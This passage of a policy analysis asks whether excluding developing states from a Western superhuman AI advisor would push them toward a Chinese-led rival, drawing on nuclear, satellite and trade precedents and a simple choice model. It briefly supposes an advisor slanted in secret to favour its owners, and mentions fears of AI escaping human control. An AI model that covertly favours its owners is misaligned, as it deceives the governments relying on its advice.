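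The act also cut off Canada, which had hosted a joint wartime laboratory in Montreal and knew more about reactors than almost any other country. Canada had much the same expertise as Britain but less reason to want a bomb, and it never tried to build one. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists it among 28 countries that had power reactors running or under construction and did not pursue nuclear weapons.

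### The bargain: help in return for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed a different approach, Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, and they would promise not to use the help for weapons. Congress loosened its restrictions on sharing nuclear technology in 1954, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, opened in 1957. The programme rested partly on the hope that sharing some knowledge could restrain a race. Researchers have since studied that idea using a formal model of AI development.

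American officials also wanted influence. Miller quotes a 1957 report in which the US National Security Council expected American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology to make other countries readier to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union likewise used fuel supplies to control its clients' programmes. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that suppliers favoured allies and the enemies of their enemies.

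The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned the bargain into law in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on countries that can help them develop it to do so, with particular regard for developing countries. The five also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

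The right in Article IV is limited because it does not oblige any supplier to sell to a particular customer. The treaty also has a technical weakness, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. A government can therefore acquire much of what it needs for a weapon while claiming to want electricity. Critics call this a loophole, and Miller cites Iran as a recent user of it.

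Even so, the nuclear treaty gives states without the technology something in exchange for their restraint. The WAICO agreement and the Pax Silica Declaration do not clearly do this. Treaty members can cite the treaty when a supplier refuses them help, and in return they submit to inspection, while neither AI arrangement has inspectors.

### India's test and what suppliers did next

In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water, which lets that type of reactor run on natural uranium. India promised to use both peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for international inspection. Indian engineers extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel at a plant they had built themselves. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation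 Treaty, so the test did not violate it.

India had been a favoured recipient, so its test is evidence of the danger of sharing without checks. Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members ask for safeguards on their exports. In 1978 the United States began requiring inspection of all of a customer's nuclear sites as a condition of export, including sites built without American help. The group adopted the same condition in 1992. Agreement among suppliers mattered because a customer could otherwise go elsewhere, and some studies Miller reviews argue that competition for customers had weakened export standards. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on AI.

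India now became an excluded state itself, because the 1978 law barred American civil nuclear cooperation with it (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). India had trained engineers and continued alone, building reactors slowly and testing more weapons in 1998. In July 2005 President Bush agreed with India's prime minister to reopen the trade, although India still had its bombs and remained outside the treaty. American officials saw India as a counterweight to China, according to Fuhrmann in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. Carnegie Endowment argued that the deal would harm efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and do little to align India with American strategy. Britain had also regained access after building what the United States had withheld, but both countries were more strategically important to Washington than most developing states are.

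Most states that lost access to sensitive nuclear technology did not build a bomb. In the 1970s the United States opposed sales of equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that the United States blocked each sale or obtained stricter safeguards. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for their defence, gave up their weapons programmes. Of the five, only Pakistan is known to have built a bomb. A Pakistani engineer brought home enrichment designs from the Netherlands, and American officials believed that China supplied a weapon design. Pakistan is the nearest nuclear parallel to a developing state that loses access to Western AI and turns to a rival supplier, but India's nuclear test was also a motive for its weapons programme.

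Egypt, Libya and Syria pursued nuclear weapons without an energy programme and also failed. Miller counts seventeen weapons programmes since 1954, seven of which produced a bomb. Many more governments never started a weapons programme.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested the effect of civilian help on a much larger scale, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. In his statistical tests, recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help creates trained people and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a bomb cheaper to build and more tempting.

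Cause and effect are difficult to separate here. A country with a dangerous neighbour may want both a powerful ally and nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann's dissertation found that states already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. Some of the relationship may therefore exist because suppliers tended to help states that were already seeking weapons.

Four researchers replied to the article in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had linked the acquisition of weapons to sensitive help, such as bomb designs or equipment for producing fissile material, in a separate study. Miller later followed countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and argued in detail that nuclear power programmes, at least, do not have the effect many people fear.

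| Country in a given year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme that year |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| A power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The higher figure is based on only about four programmes, compared with eleven in the other group. Once Miller accounted for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with a nuclear power programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be chance. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. With so few cases, Miller's test could also miss a real effect of moderate size.

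The two findings are compatible because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreement, including those for research and training, while Miller counted power reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Miller also argues that power stations restrain their owners because they attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and most depend on imported fuel that suppliers can withhold. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

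These findings come from a very different technology, but they suggest that the form of AI help matters. Skills stay in a country after a supplier leaves and could help it build its own system. A state that depends on hosted access is like a reactor owner who must keep buying fuel, and it has more to lose from defying its supplier.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system, which would mostly have served rich countries. The US government instead chose to have an international organisation own a single worldwide network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the British research group Forethought, attributes this choice mainly to competition with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries.

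The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in August 1964. Members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. They could own their ground stations and had free access to the system's inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private American company created under a 1962 law, managed the network.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% at the start. Later members could hold no more than 17% of the votes combined, which kept the American share above half. If sixty newcomers had divided the 17% equally, each would have had less than 0.3%. The most important decisions needed 12.5% beyond the American votes, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

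Developing states had no part in the 1964 negotiations over Intelsat. The United States expected them to demand one vote per country and thought it could persuade them to accept its terms later. Developing states had no satellites or rockets, so they could not build a substitute. But any state in the International Telecommunication Union could join Intelsat, which had more than 80 members by 1973. New agreements that year capped the American share at 40% and gave every member state one vote in an assembly. A board with votes weighted by use still ran the system.

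Developing members also got a useful service. The US government had chosen satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, partly because their ground stations were cheaper than those AT&T's design required. Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones for the same service, so poor countries benefited when competition pushed prices down. The arrangement also depended on politics. Once the Cold War ended, the United States had less interest in winning over developing countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

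### The Soviet alternative

The Soviet Union and eight of its allies signed an agreement in 1971 to create Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat, which started work the next year. Few countries joined, even though each member had one vote, which should have appealed to those with tiny shares in Intelsat. By the mid-1980s Intersputnik had about fourteen members, while Intelsat had more than a hundred.

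Intelsat's open membership is one likely reason more countries did not join Intersputnik. Intelsat had covered the whole world since 1969, so a government that wanted international telephone calls and television could join a working network, and an equal vote in Intersputnik's smaller one was a poor substitute. But Intersputnik is an imperfect test of whether openness prevents rival blocs, because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and needed satellites mainly for communication at home. A stronger competitor might have attracted more members even if Intelsat had stayed open.

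### Symphonie and Ariane

Rich countries caused Intelsat more trouble. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival in the early 1960s, but they lacked the technology and negotiated as a group instead. By the early 1970s France and West Germany had developed a communications satellite, Symphonie, but they had no way to launch it because Europe's own rocket had failed repeatedly.

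The alternative was an American launch, but a 1965 presidential order had banned launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from American soil. Later policy still protected Intelsat from competitors. NASA launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in December 1974 on condition that the two countries use it only for experiments and not sell its services.

European governments had approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973, after several years of argument with Washington over launch terms. France wanted independence in space regardless of the conditions on Symphonie, and it paid most of the cost, but the dispute helped it convince more hesitant partners that they could not rely on American rockets. Ariane first flew in December 1979. In 1983 it launched the first satellite of Eutelsat, a European network that competed with Intelsat, and it later won about half the world market for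 commercial launches.

Here a restriction did lead states to pool their resources and build a rival, but those states were wealthy, had an aerospace industry, and needed more than six years. Indonesia, which had neither advantage, bought a satellite from an American company, and NASA launched it in 1976. The satellite was for domestic use, so it threatened Intelsat's business less than Symphonie did.

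### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. It thinks weighted votes could leave the United States in primary control while giving allies real influence, and that a shared project would be more legitimate than a solely American one. It considers Intelsat a promising design if governments want such a project, but does not claim that the project is desirable.

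Developing states might again join late. Forethought suggests starting with a few allies, perhaps only the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because the military uses of AGI would make wider sharing difficult. Other countries could join later with more limited access. Forethought favours sharing the benefits with non-members but does not settle how.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) sets out a more detailed version in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. A small group of democracies would found the project and hold votes tied to their investment, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. He describes the note as work in progress that he does not plan to pursue.

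Such a ban would make membership terms matter far more than they did in Intelsat, which never stopped a country from laying its own telephone cable. Votes based on use or investment would also give little power to countries where few people use AI. If the project built a superhuman advisor, developing states would benefit more from Intelsat features that served them well, such as open membership and equal prices, than from its voting system. This is an inference, since neither proposal concerns a system that only gives advice.

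### Who could build a substitute

| Excluded state | What it could not get | Means to build a substitute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | American nuclear information and material | Scientists from the wartime project, and industry | Its own bomb in 1952, renewed cooperation in 1958 |
| Canada, 1946 | The same | Reactor expertise | Power reactors, no bomb |
| India, from 1978 | American civil nuclear trade | Trained engineers and some reactors | Slow progress alone, more tests, a deal in 2005 |
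| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | Sensitive nuclear equipment | Some industry, but dependent on American protection | No bomb |
| Pakistan, 1970s | Sensitive nuclear equipment | Few at first, then foreign designs | Its own bomb |
| Developing states, 1964 | A say in founding Intelsat | None | Many joined later on terms set by others |
| France and West Germany, early 1970s | American launches for a commercial satellite | An aerospace industry and willing partners | Ariane |

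The states that built substitutes had skilled people, money or a foreign supplier, as well as a strong motive. Britain and India worked largely alone, so neither created anything like a rival consortium. The table probably exaggerates how often exclusion backfires, because these cases are famous and historians have written less about governments that lost access and went without.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

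A single theft or publication of the model file could suddenly end a state's exclusion from a superhuman AI advisor, because the file can be copied at almost no cost. Nuclear weapons and satellites are harder to reproduce, since each bomb needs new fissile material and each satellite needs a rocket. After Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb design to the Soviet Union, the country still needed several years to make the plutonium and build a device. A state that obtained the advisor's file could run it within days if it had enough chips.

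The pace of AI development might make excluded states less likely to build their own advisor than these precedents suggest. Britain took almost six years from its formal decision to its first nuclear test, and Ariane took over six years from approval to first flight. If open-weight models stayed only about three months behind closed ones, an excluded state would have a substitute long before any consortium could build one. But if the advisor's owners kept it private and used it to speed up their own research, a consortium that took six years might produce something as outdated as Britain's first bomb, and governments that foresaw this might not start.

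AI also differs from both precedents in who owns the technology. The US government owned the country's fissile material, controlled its launches and created the company that managed Intelsat, so it could offer other states a share of what it controlled. Private companies own today's frontier models and most of the chips. The US government could order Anthropic to cut off foreigners in a single evening, but it would need the company's agreement or a new law to promise developing states lasting access.

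## Whether exclusion pushes states toward a rival consortium

A government may join a rival organisation because it has lost access to Western technology, because it fears losing access, or because joining requires almost nothing of it. The table compares eight cases, and its last column rates how strong the evidence is that exclusion explains what the states did.

| Case | Type of exclusion | Rival available | Gap in quality | Exclusivity condition | What the states did | Evidence that exclusion was the cause |
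|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cut-off, June 2026 | Complete but brief, and nearly universal | Chinese open-weight models | A few months | None | Protested, and mostly kept their suppliers | Very weak, since few changed anything |
| India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Kenya, 2025–26 | Mild, and much the same for all four | WAICO and Chinese models | Small in models, large in chips | The United States drafted one but apparently never sent it | All but India joined WAICO | Weak, since similar treatment led to different choices |
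| Russia, Iran and Cuba, 2026 | Long-standing American sanctions | WAICO and Chinese models | Small in models, large in chips | None | Joined WAICO | Moderate, though all three were already close to China |
| Britain, 1946 | Nuclear information and material | None | Not applicable | None | Built its own bomb | Weak, since it probably wanted one anyway |
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | Sensitive nuclear equipment | Few willing suppliers | Unclear | None, but both relied on American protection | Gave up their weapons programmes | Moderate evidence that dependence outweighed exclusion |
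| Pakistan, 1970s | Sensitive nuclear equipment | Dutch designs and probably a Chinese one | Small enough to work | None | Built its own bomb | Moderate, since India's test was also a motive |
| Developing states and Intelsat, from 1964 | No say in its founding, but open membership | Intersputnik, from 1971 | Large | No ban on joining both | Mostly joined Intelsat | Moderate evidence that openness kept them |
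| France and West Germany, early 1970s | No launches for commercial satellites | None | Europe's own rocket had failed | Symphonie had to stay experimental | Built Ariane with other Europeans | Moderate to strong, though France wanted a rocket regardless |

Ariane is the only case in which exclusion helped produce a new consortium, and its members were rich. Pakistan found other suppliers without forming or joining any organisation.

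A superhuman advisor might create a situation in which a developing state lacks access for years while its neighbours have it and a comparable rival is willing to admit the state. None of the eight cases matches this. The AI cases involved a rival but hardly any lasting exclusion, except for states under sanctions, while most of the older cases involved real exclusion but no rival worth joining. Past behaviour therefore can't settle whether exclusion would push states toward a rival, which leaves only theory about how states choose between institutions.

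### Leaving, complaining and building something else

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by a company or organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. Loyalty makes people complain for longer before they go.

A state that uses a hosted advisor can complain to the owners or leave, though losing a small customer would do them little harm. A state without access can't threaten to leave, and the owners have little commercial reason to listen to its complaints, so supporting a rival may be its only way to put pressure on them. Governments might do this even if the rival's system were poor, in the hope of gaining access to the better one.

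Forethought recommends this tactic to middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China. It argues that they need China as a "plan B" in case the United States refuses them frontier AI, and that they can use this alternative to bargain for American access only if it is credible. Its main example is a threat to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, though it admits this is far outside what governments would now consider. Japan or the Netherlands could make such a threat, but Kenya could not.

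Morse and Keohane's *Contested multilateralism* (2014) describes how groups of states use one international institution to challenge another. They may move an issue to an existing body that suits them better, or create a new one. This can happen when states are dissatisfied with an institution, cannot get it to change, and have an alternative. If their threat to leave for the alternative is credible, the old institution will normally adapt, unless a powerful member or the institution's own officials block the change. States may carry out the threat because nobody believed it or someone blocked the concessions.

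Powerful states find it much easier to create a credible alternative. A coalition of mostly weak states may manage only a symbolic challenge, although that can still have a long-run effect. Morse and Keohane cite a 1976 resolution in which the UN General Assembly objected to International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans to South Africa. It had no prospect of stopping the loans, but it may have contributed to a shift in opinion that later led to restrictions.

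On this account, developing states denied access to an advisor would need China, or another strong state, to lead them. WAICO gives them a leader but has issued no rules, so it does not yet fit the definition of a challenge, which requires rules or practices that conflict with those of an existing institution. Morse and Keohane also present their work as a way to describe such contests, not as a theory of when they occur, so it can't be used to estimate how likely exclusion is to start one.

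### The infrastructure bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is an example of a more substantial rival. When China proposed the bank in 2013, it had the world's second-largest economy but less than 4% of the votes at the IMF. IMF members had agreed in 2010 to raise China's share, but the US Congress had not approved the change. The United States urged its allies not to join the bank, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members.

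Exclusion was not the cause here either. China and the bank's borrowers already belonged to the World Bank and the IMF, and none of them had to leave. China wanted more influence, and the borrowers wanted another lender. India is the bank's second-largest shareholder and has been its biggest borrower. It joined before its 2020 border clash with China, but has stayed a member and kept borrowing since. India evidently considered loans from a Chinese-led body worth the political discomfort, so its quarrel with China may explain only part of its absence from WAICO.

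A rival institution can also lead to a settlement. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that creating a new institution is costly, so doing it shows that dissatisfied states are serious. This can bring concessions later, even though cooperation suffers at first. Congress approved the IMF reform in December 2015, a month before the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened. The timing fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the reform had been pending for five years and passed as part of a much larger budget deal. Governments that joined WAICO gave up almost nothing, so their signatures are a much weaker sign of resolve than the capital that members paid into the bank.

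### Joining an arrangement one dislikes

States sometimes react to the danger of exclusion by joining an arrangement they object to. Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, argues that Mexico and Canada did this with NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. In his view, nobody coerced them, and both governments joined an agreement they intensely disliked because they were afraid of being left behind.

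The reasoning assumes that a state most prefers the status quo, then joining on poor terms, then staying out while others go ahead. Once others go ahead, the status quo is no longer available, so the state joins even though it ends up worse off than before. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber calls the founders' advantage "go-it-alone power" because many of them would still benefit if the losers left. He also applies the idea to Europe's monetary union.

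Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomes this insight into why states join but disputes Gruber's explanation of why they have done less balancing, or banding together against a stronger power. The dispute matters here because joining a rival consortium to resist the advisor's owners would be a form of balancing. If states have largely stopped balancing for reasons that would not hold for a superhuman AI, their behavior in recent decades is a poor guide to how excluded states would respond.

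Patent rules put developing countries in a position like Mexico's. In the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection, but developing countries could resist it in the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency where each country has one vote. Rich countries therefore moved the issue to trade negotiations. The resulting 1994 agreement, TRIPS, set minimum standards for all members of the new World Trade Organization. According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries accepted it because they would otherwise have missed the tariff cuts that came with membership. They later used other international bodies to challenge the agreement.

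The owners of a superhuman advisor would have much go-it-alone power, since the advisor would work just as well without Kenya. If they offered Kenya poor terms, Gruber's reasoning suggests that it would probably accept, as developing states accepted tiny voting shares in Intelsat. But this reasoning applies only if Kenya is allowed to join. If the owners refuse to admit it, Kenya can't accept even poor terms. A stingy offer might therefore keep more states out of a rival consortium than no offer would. This is an inference from trade and satellites, where staying out was costly but rarely threatened a country's security.

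### A choice with invented numbers

A simple model shows how the risk of a cut-off and the quality of the rival combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a state values reliable access to a Western superhuman advisor at 100 and a rival's offer at 70. Let p be the probability that it loses its hosted access and has nothing to put in its place, which it values at zero. Relying on the Western advisor is then worth 100(1 − p) on average. The state prefers the rival when

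100(1 − p) < 70, so when p > 0.3.

If the rival's offer is worth only 10, p must exceed 0.9, so a state with such a poor alternative would put up with a very unreliable supplier.

Under full exclusion, p is 1 and the Western advisor is worth nothing to the state, so the state prefers any rival that offers something of value. If the state can belong to both, it uses the Western advisor when it has access and the rival's system when it doesn't. If the rival's offer is worth R, membership in both is worth 100(1 − p) + Rp.

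| Chance of losing Western access (p) | Value of rival's offer (R) | Western advisor only | Rival only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 97 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 88 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 64 |
| 1 (full exclusion) | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 (full exclusion) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A state is never worse off belonging to both consortia than to only one, as long as dual membership costs nothing. That fits Kazakhstan's behaviour. It also means a state gains by joining the rival early only if the rival would turn it away later or take a long time to connect it. Otherwise it can wait until it loses Western access and get the same result.

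An exclusivity condition changes this by making states that join both more likely to be cut off. For example, a state might value Western access at 90 and have a 10% risk of losing it. If the state values the rival's offer at 70, joining both remains attractive unless it raises that risk above one in three. If it values the offer at 10, the limit is one in nine, barely more than the risk it already runs. The threat of expulsion therefore deters states most when the rival's offer is weak, although the Western owners need the threat least in that case.

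The June cut-off lasted eighteen days, about 5% of a year. If a similar one happened every year, a state would lose roughly 5 of its 100, far less than the 30 needed to make the rival more attractive. But the actual damage may be greater, because a tax office that had reorganised its work around the advisor could be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it. If the state values losing access at −50 instead of the model's zero, it prefers the rival's offer of 70 once p exceeds 0.2.

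A rival may also be unreliable, which makes its offer less attractive. China's draft export controls are most lenient on hosted access, which China could later withdraw. If the state has a 20% chance of losing the rival's service, an offer of 70 is worth 56, and the state prefers it only if p exceeds 0.44.

The model leaves out a third option, which is to download and run an open-weight AI. If that were worth 40 to an excluded state, a rival consortium offering 10 would have little appeal. The state might still sign the rival's treaty for other reasons, but it would rely on its own copy of the AI. The value of 100 is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how much better the advisor is than everything else and on whether the state's competitors have it.

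### What new members could add

Excluded states might not help a rival consortium build a comparable advisor, even if many of them joined it. Anthropic, which argues that democracies should lead in AI, calls compute the most important ingredient of a frontier model. China is short of compute, and developing states have very little to spare.

Minerals would not solve that problem. China already makes nearly all of the world's gallium, so the 15 tonnes a year that a Kazakh company plans to produce would matter more to American buyers than to China. China's main difficulty is making advanced chips, because it lacks the best chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China, and no WAICO member can supply a substitute. Members could hurt the original advisor's owners by refusing to sell them minerals, but they would lose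 the income, and the published accounts of the WAICO agreement mention no duty to refuse.

Electricity is a similar case. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, so Kenya's geothermal power would be more useful to an American company looking for somewhere to build than to a Chinese one. Much of what developing states can offer is worth more to the United States than to China, which gives the owners of a Western advisor a practical reason to include those states.

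Some countries could add to a rival consortium's compute by hosting data centres. Chatham House names Malaysia among WAICO's founders, and Malaysia has large data centres with American chips, some of which Chinese companies rented before WAICO existed. The US rule of November 2026, however, requires a licence for renting out large amounts of compute. A host willing to ignore American rules could help a rival for a while, but it would struggle to buy the next generation of chips.

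Markets matter because sales pay for training, but sales to governments alone would not bring in much. At DeepSeek's price, the ministry with 10,000 officials in the earlier example would pay $490 a month. Renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $210 million, which is about what 36,000 such ministries, with 360 million officials in total, would pay in a year. Ordinary users could bring in far more. WAICO's members outside China have about 1.9 billion people, and if one in ten paid a dollar a month, the revenue would be $2.3 billion a year, enough for about eleven such runs. The cost of serving these users would reduce that amount, and many people would use a free version. Chinese companies can also sell to these people without their governments joining anything, although exclusion from the Western advisor would remove the main competitor.

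Data from new members, such as medical records from Brazil or recordings of spoken Hausa, would fill gaps and help a rival serve those members. It would probably do less for the advisor's general ability, because China already has a huge amount of data and the hardest questions in science do not depend on local records. Skilled people might help more than data. Brazil, Vietnam and Pakistan all have many engineers, and a rival that gave them good computers and interesting problems could attract some who now leave for the United States.

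According to Chatham House, China wants to use the influence of Global South countries to help set AI norms. Their votes in international bodies could affect whose AI system other governments accept, even though those votes would not help train it.

The balance would change if the United States also kept a superhuman advisor from richer countries. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control equipment, materials or factories that China cannot replace. If even one of them then sold China what it now withholds, the rival consortium could gain more than it would from dozens of poorer members. This is unlikely while those countries rely on American protection. But the ban that American officials ordered in June 2026 applied to Japanese and Dutch citizens as well as Kenyans.

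A Chinese-led group might also have a different aim. Chatham House reports that China's vision for AI governance rules out systems that train themselves and escape human control. An advisor that only answered questions could fit that vision, and Chinese officials might revise the vision if a Western advisor appeared. For now, though, excluded states cannot assume that China wants to build a superhuman advisor.

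Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat the abilities of AI models as decisive when manufacturing, energy, minerals, engineering talent and alliances also make countries strong. If model abilities are not decisive, new members could make a rival bloc more powerful overall without bringing it closer to having a superhuman advisor. His question has less force for such an advisor than for today's models, since good enough advice might improve most of the other strengths he lists.

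### The entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes using the benefits of AI to draw states into a coalition instead of keeping them out. He and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, call this strategy the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick"), and would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a growing number of countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy (the "carrot"). Amodei compared this with Atoms for Peace. He argued that even the adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

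The strategy relies on go-it-alone power, since the coalition would keep its lead whether or not others joined. In the choice model, it offers states the 100 only in exchange for political support. Brazil and Ghana, both democracies, might give up little by agreeing. In Vietnam or Kazakhstan, a promise to promote democracy could threaten the government's hold on power, so the government might prefer a rival worth much less than 70. The coalition would therefore probably lose some states that an unconditional offer would have kept. Atoms for Peace had no such condition, and it spread technology to governments of all kinds.

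The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy later that month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West pursued it, China almost certainly would too, and both would neglect safety to get ahead. He called this a suicide race because both sides would lose if either built AI that nobody could control, and he thought people were closer to building such AI than to learning how to control it. He preferred "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with particular tasks. Under his proposal, each country would set safety standards for its own sake, and companies could not release more general systems until they had shown those systems were safe.

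A commenter replying to Tegmark identified the main disagreement as whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a Chinese-led world more than uncontrolled AI will find the entente more attractive. Tegmark's plan would give developing states little more influence than Amodei's. He expected that once the United States and China had adopted standards, they would have a reason to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same.

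Amodei has since dropped his call to move quickly but kept the aim of staying ahead. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) supported coordination with China on safety in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wanted the United States to keep its export controls. He still opposed a pause and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Staying ahead also suits his company, which would benefit from rules that held back its Chinese competitors.

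Some of his critics doubt that China would cooperate on those terms. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objected that he could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. If Salib is right, the entente's last step, in which the adversaries give up and take the bargain, is unlikely. China would keep building, and excluded states would still have a possible rival to turn to.

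Developing countries have also lost prominence in the plan. In 2024 Amodei proposed offering them the benefits of AI in return for their support. The plan's three steps in 2026 concern AI companies, democratic governments and authoritarian governments, and none offers developing countries access to AI. Kenya, for example, is a democracy, but it has no frontier AI company that could join an agreement among such companies.

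## What rival consortia would do to a superhuman advisor's legitimacy

A Chinese-led consortium might never build an advisor as good as the Western one, but it could still affect whether governments accept the Western one's advice. A government that distrusted the Western advisor could reject its advice more easily if it had another advisor to consult. The second advisor could also strengthen the Western one's legitimacy by confirming its answers.

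### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it has that right. An advisor that quietly favoured its owners might win acceptance through clever publicity, while people might reject a fair one because they disliked the country that ran it.

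Buchanan and Keohane wrote their tests of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules and attach penalties to breaking them. An advisor makes no rules, but if lenders refuse to help a country that ignores its advice, the advice works much like a rule and the tests become relevant.

| Test | What it requires of an institution | What it might mean for an advisor |
|---|---|---|
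| Consent | Democracies that respect rights keep agreeing to it | Kenya and Brazil accept it, as well as the United States |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating basic human rights | Its owners do not use it to hunt down dissidents |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative does much better | Its advice beats that of human experts and rival systems |
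| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals | It advises strangers as honestly as friends |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can judge it and dispute whom it answers to | Independent inspectors can test it and see its instructions |

An institution can fall short on one of the middle three tests and still be legitimate, for instance if the alternatives are worse. Consent counts toward legitimacy but does not establish it, because a weak state may join only to avoid being worse off outside. Accountability is not enough either. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. An advisor could likewise be fully accountable to its owners and to nobody else.

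The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. If an advisor's owners shut out developing states, its legitimacy with them can come only from its results.

### Two advisors and one debt

Suppose a poor country with a yearly output of $20 billion owes $20 billion, almost all of it to Western governments. Everyone agrees that the debt must fall from 100% of output to 60% within ten years. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the economy grows at the same rate as the interest on the debt. The debt then falls each year, as a share of output, only by the government's budget surplus before interest. If the creditors cancel debt worth c% of output at the start and the government runs a surplus of s% a year, the plan works when

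100 − c − 10s = 60.

The creditors own a superhuman advisor, which recommends cancelling 20 and running a surplus of 2. This gives 60, so the advice is correct, but cancelling 30 and running a surplus of 1 also gives 60. The second plan would cost the creditors another $2 billion and initially spare the country about $200 million a year in tax increases or spending cuts. Choosing between the plans means deciding whose losses matter more, and the debtor cannot see what goal the creditors gave the advisor.

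In practice, the two sides would also disagree about growth. Suppose the debtor's finance minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the smaller cancellation will be enough. An honest advisor would recommend it only if it were enough, while a slanted one would recommend it regardless. If the minister thinks the advisor is as likely to be slanted as honest, the recommendation raises the chance to

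0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The best advice in the world has raised the minister's confidence only from 50% to 67%. If independent inspectors could convince the minister that the chance of a slant was only 5%, the same recommendation would raise it to about 95%. Buchanan and Keohane compare such situations to buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic examine it. The buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. They also cite research showing that in the 1990s the IMF enforced its lending standards more leniently on countries with rich and powerful patrons, which would give a debtor some grounds for suspicion.

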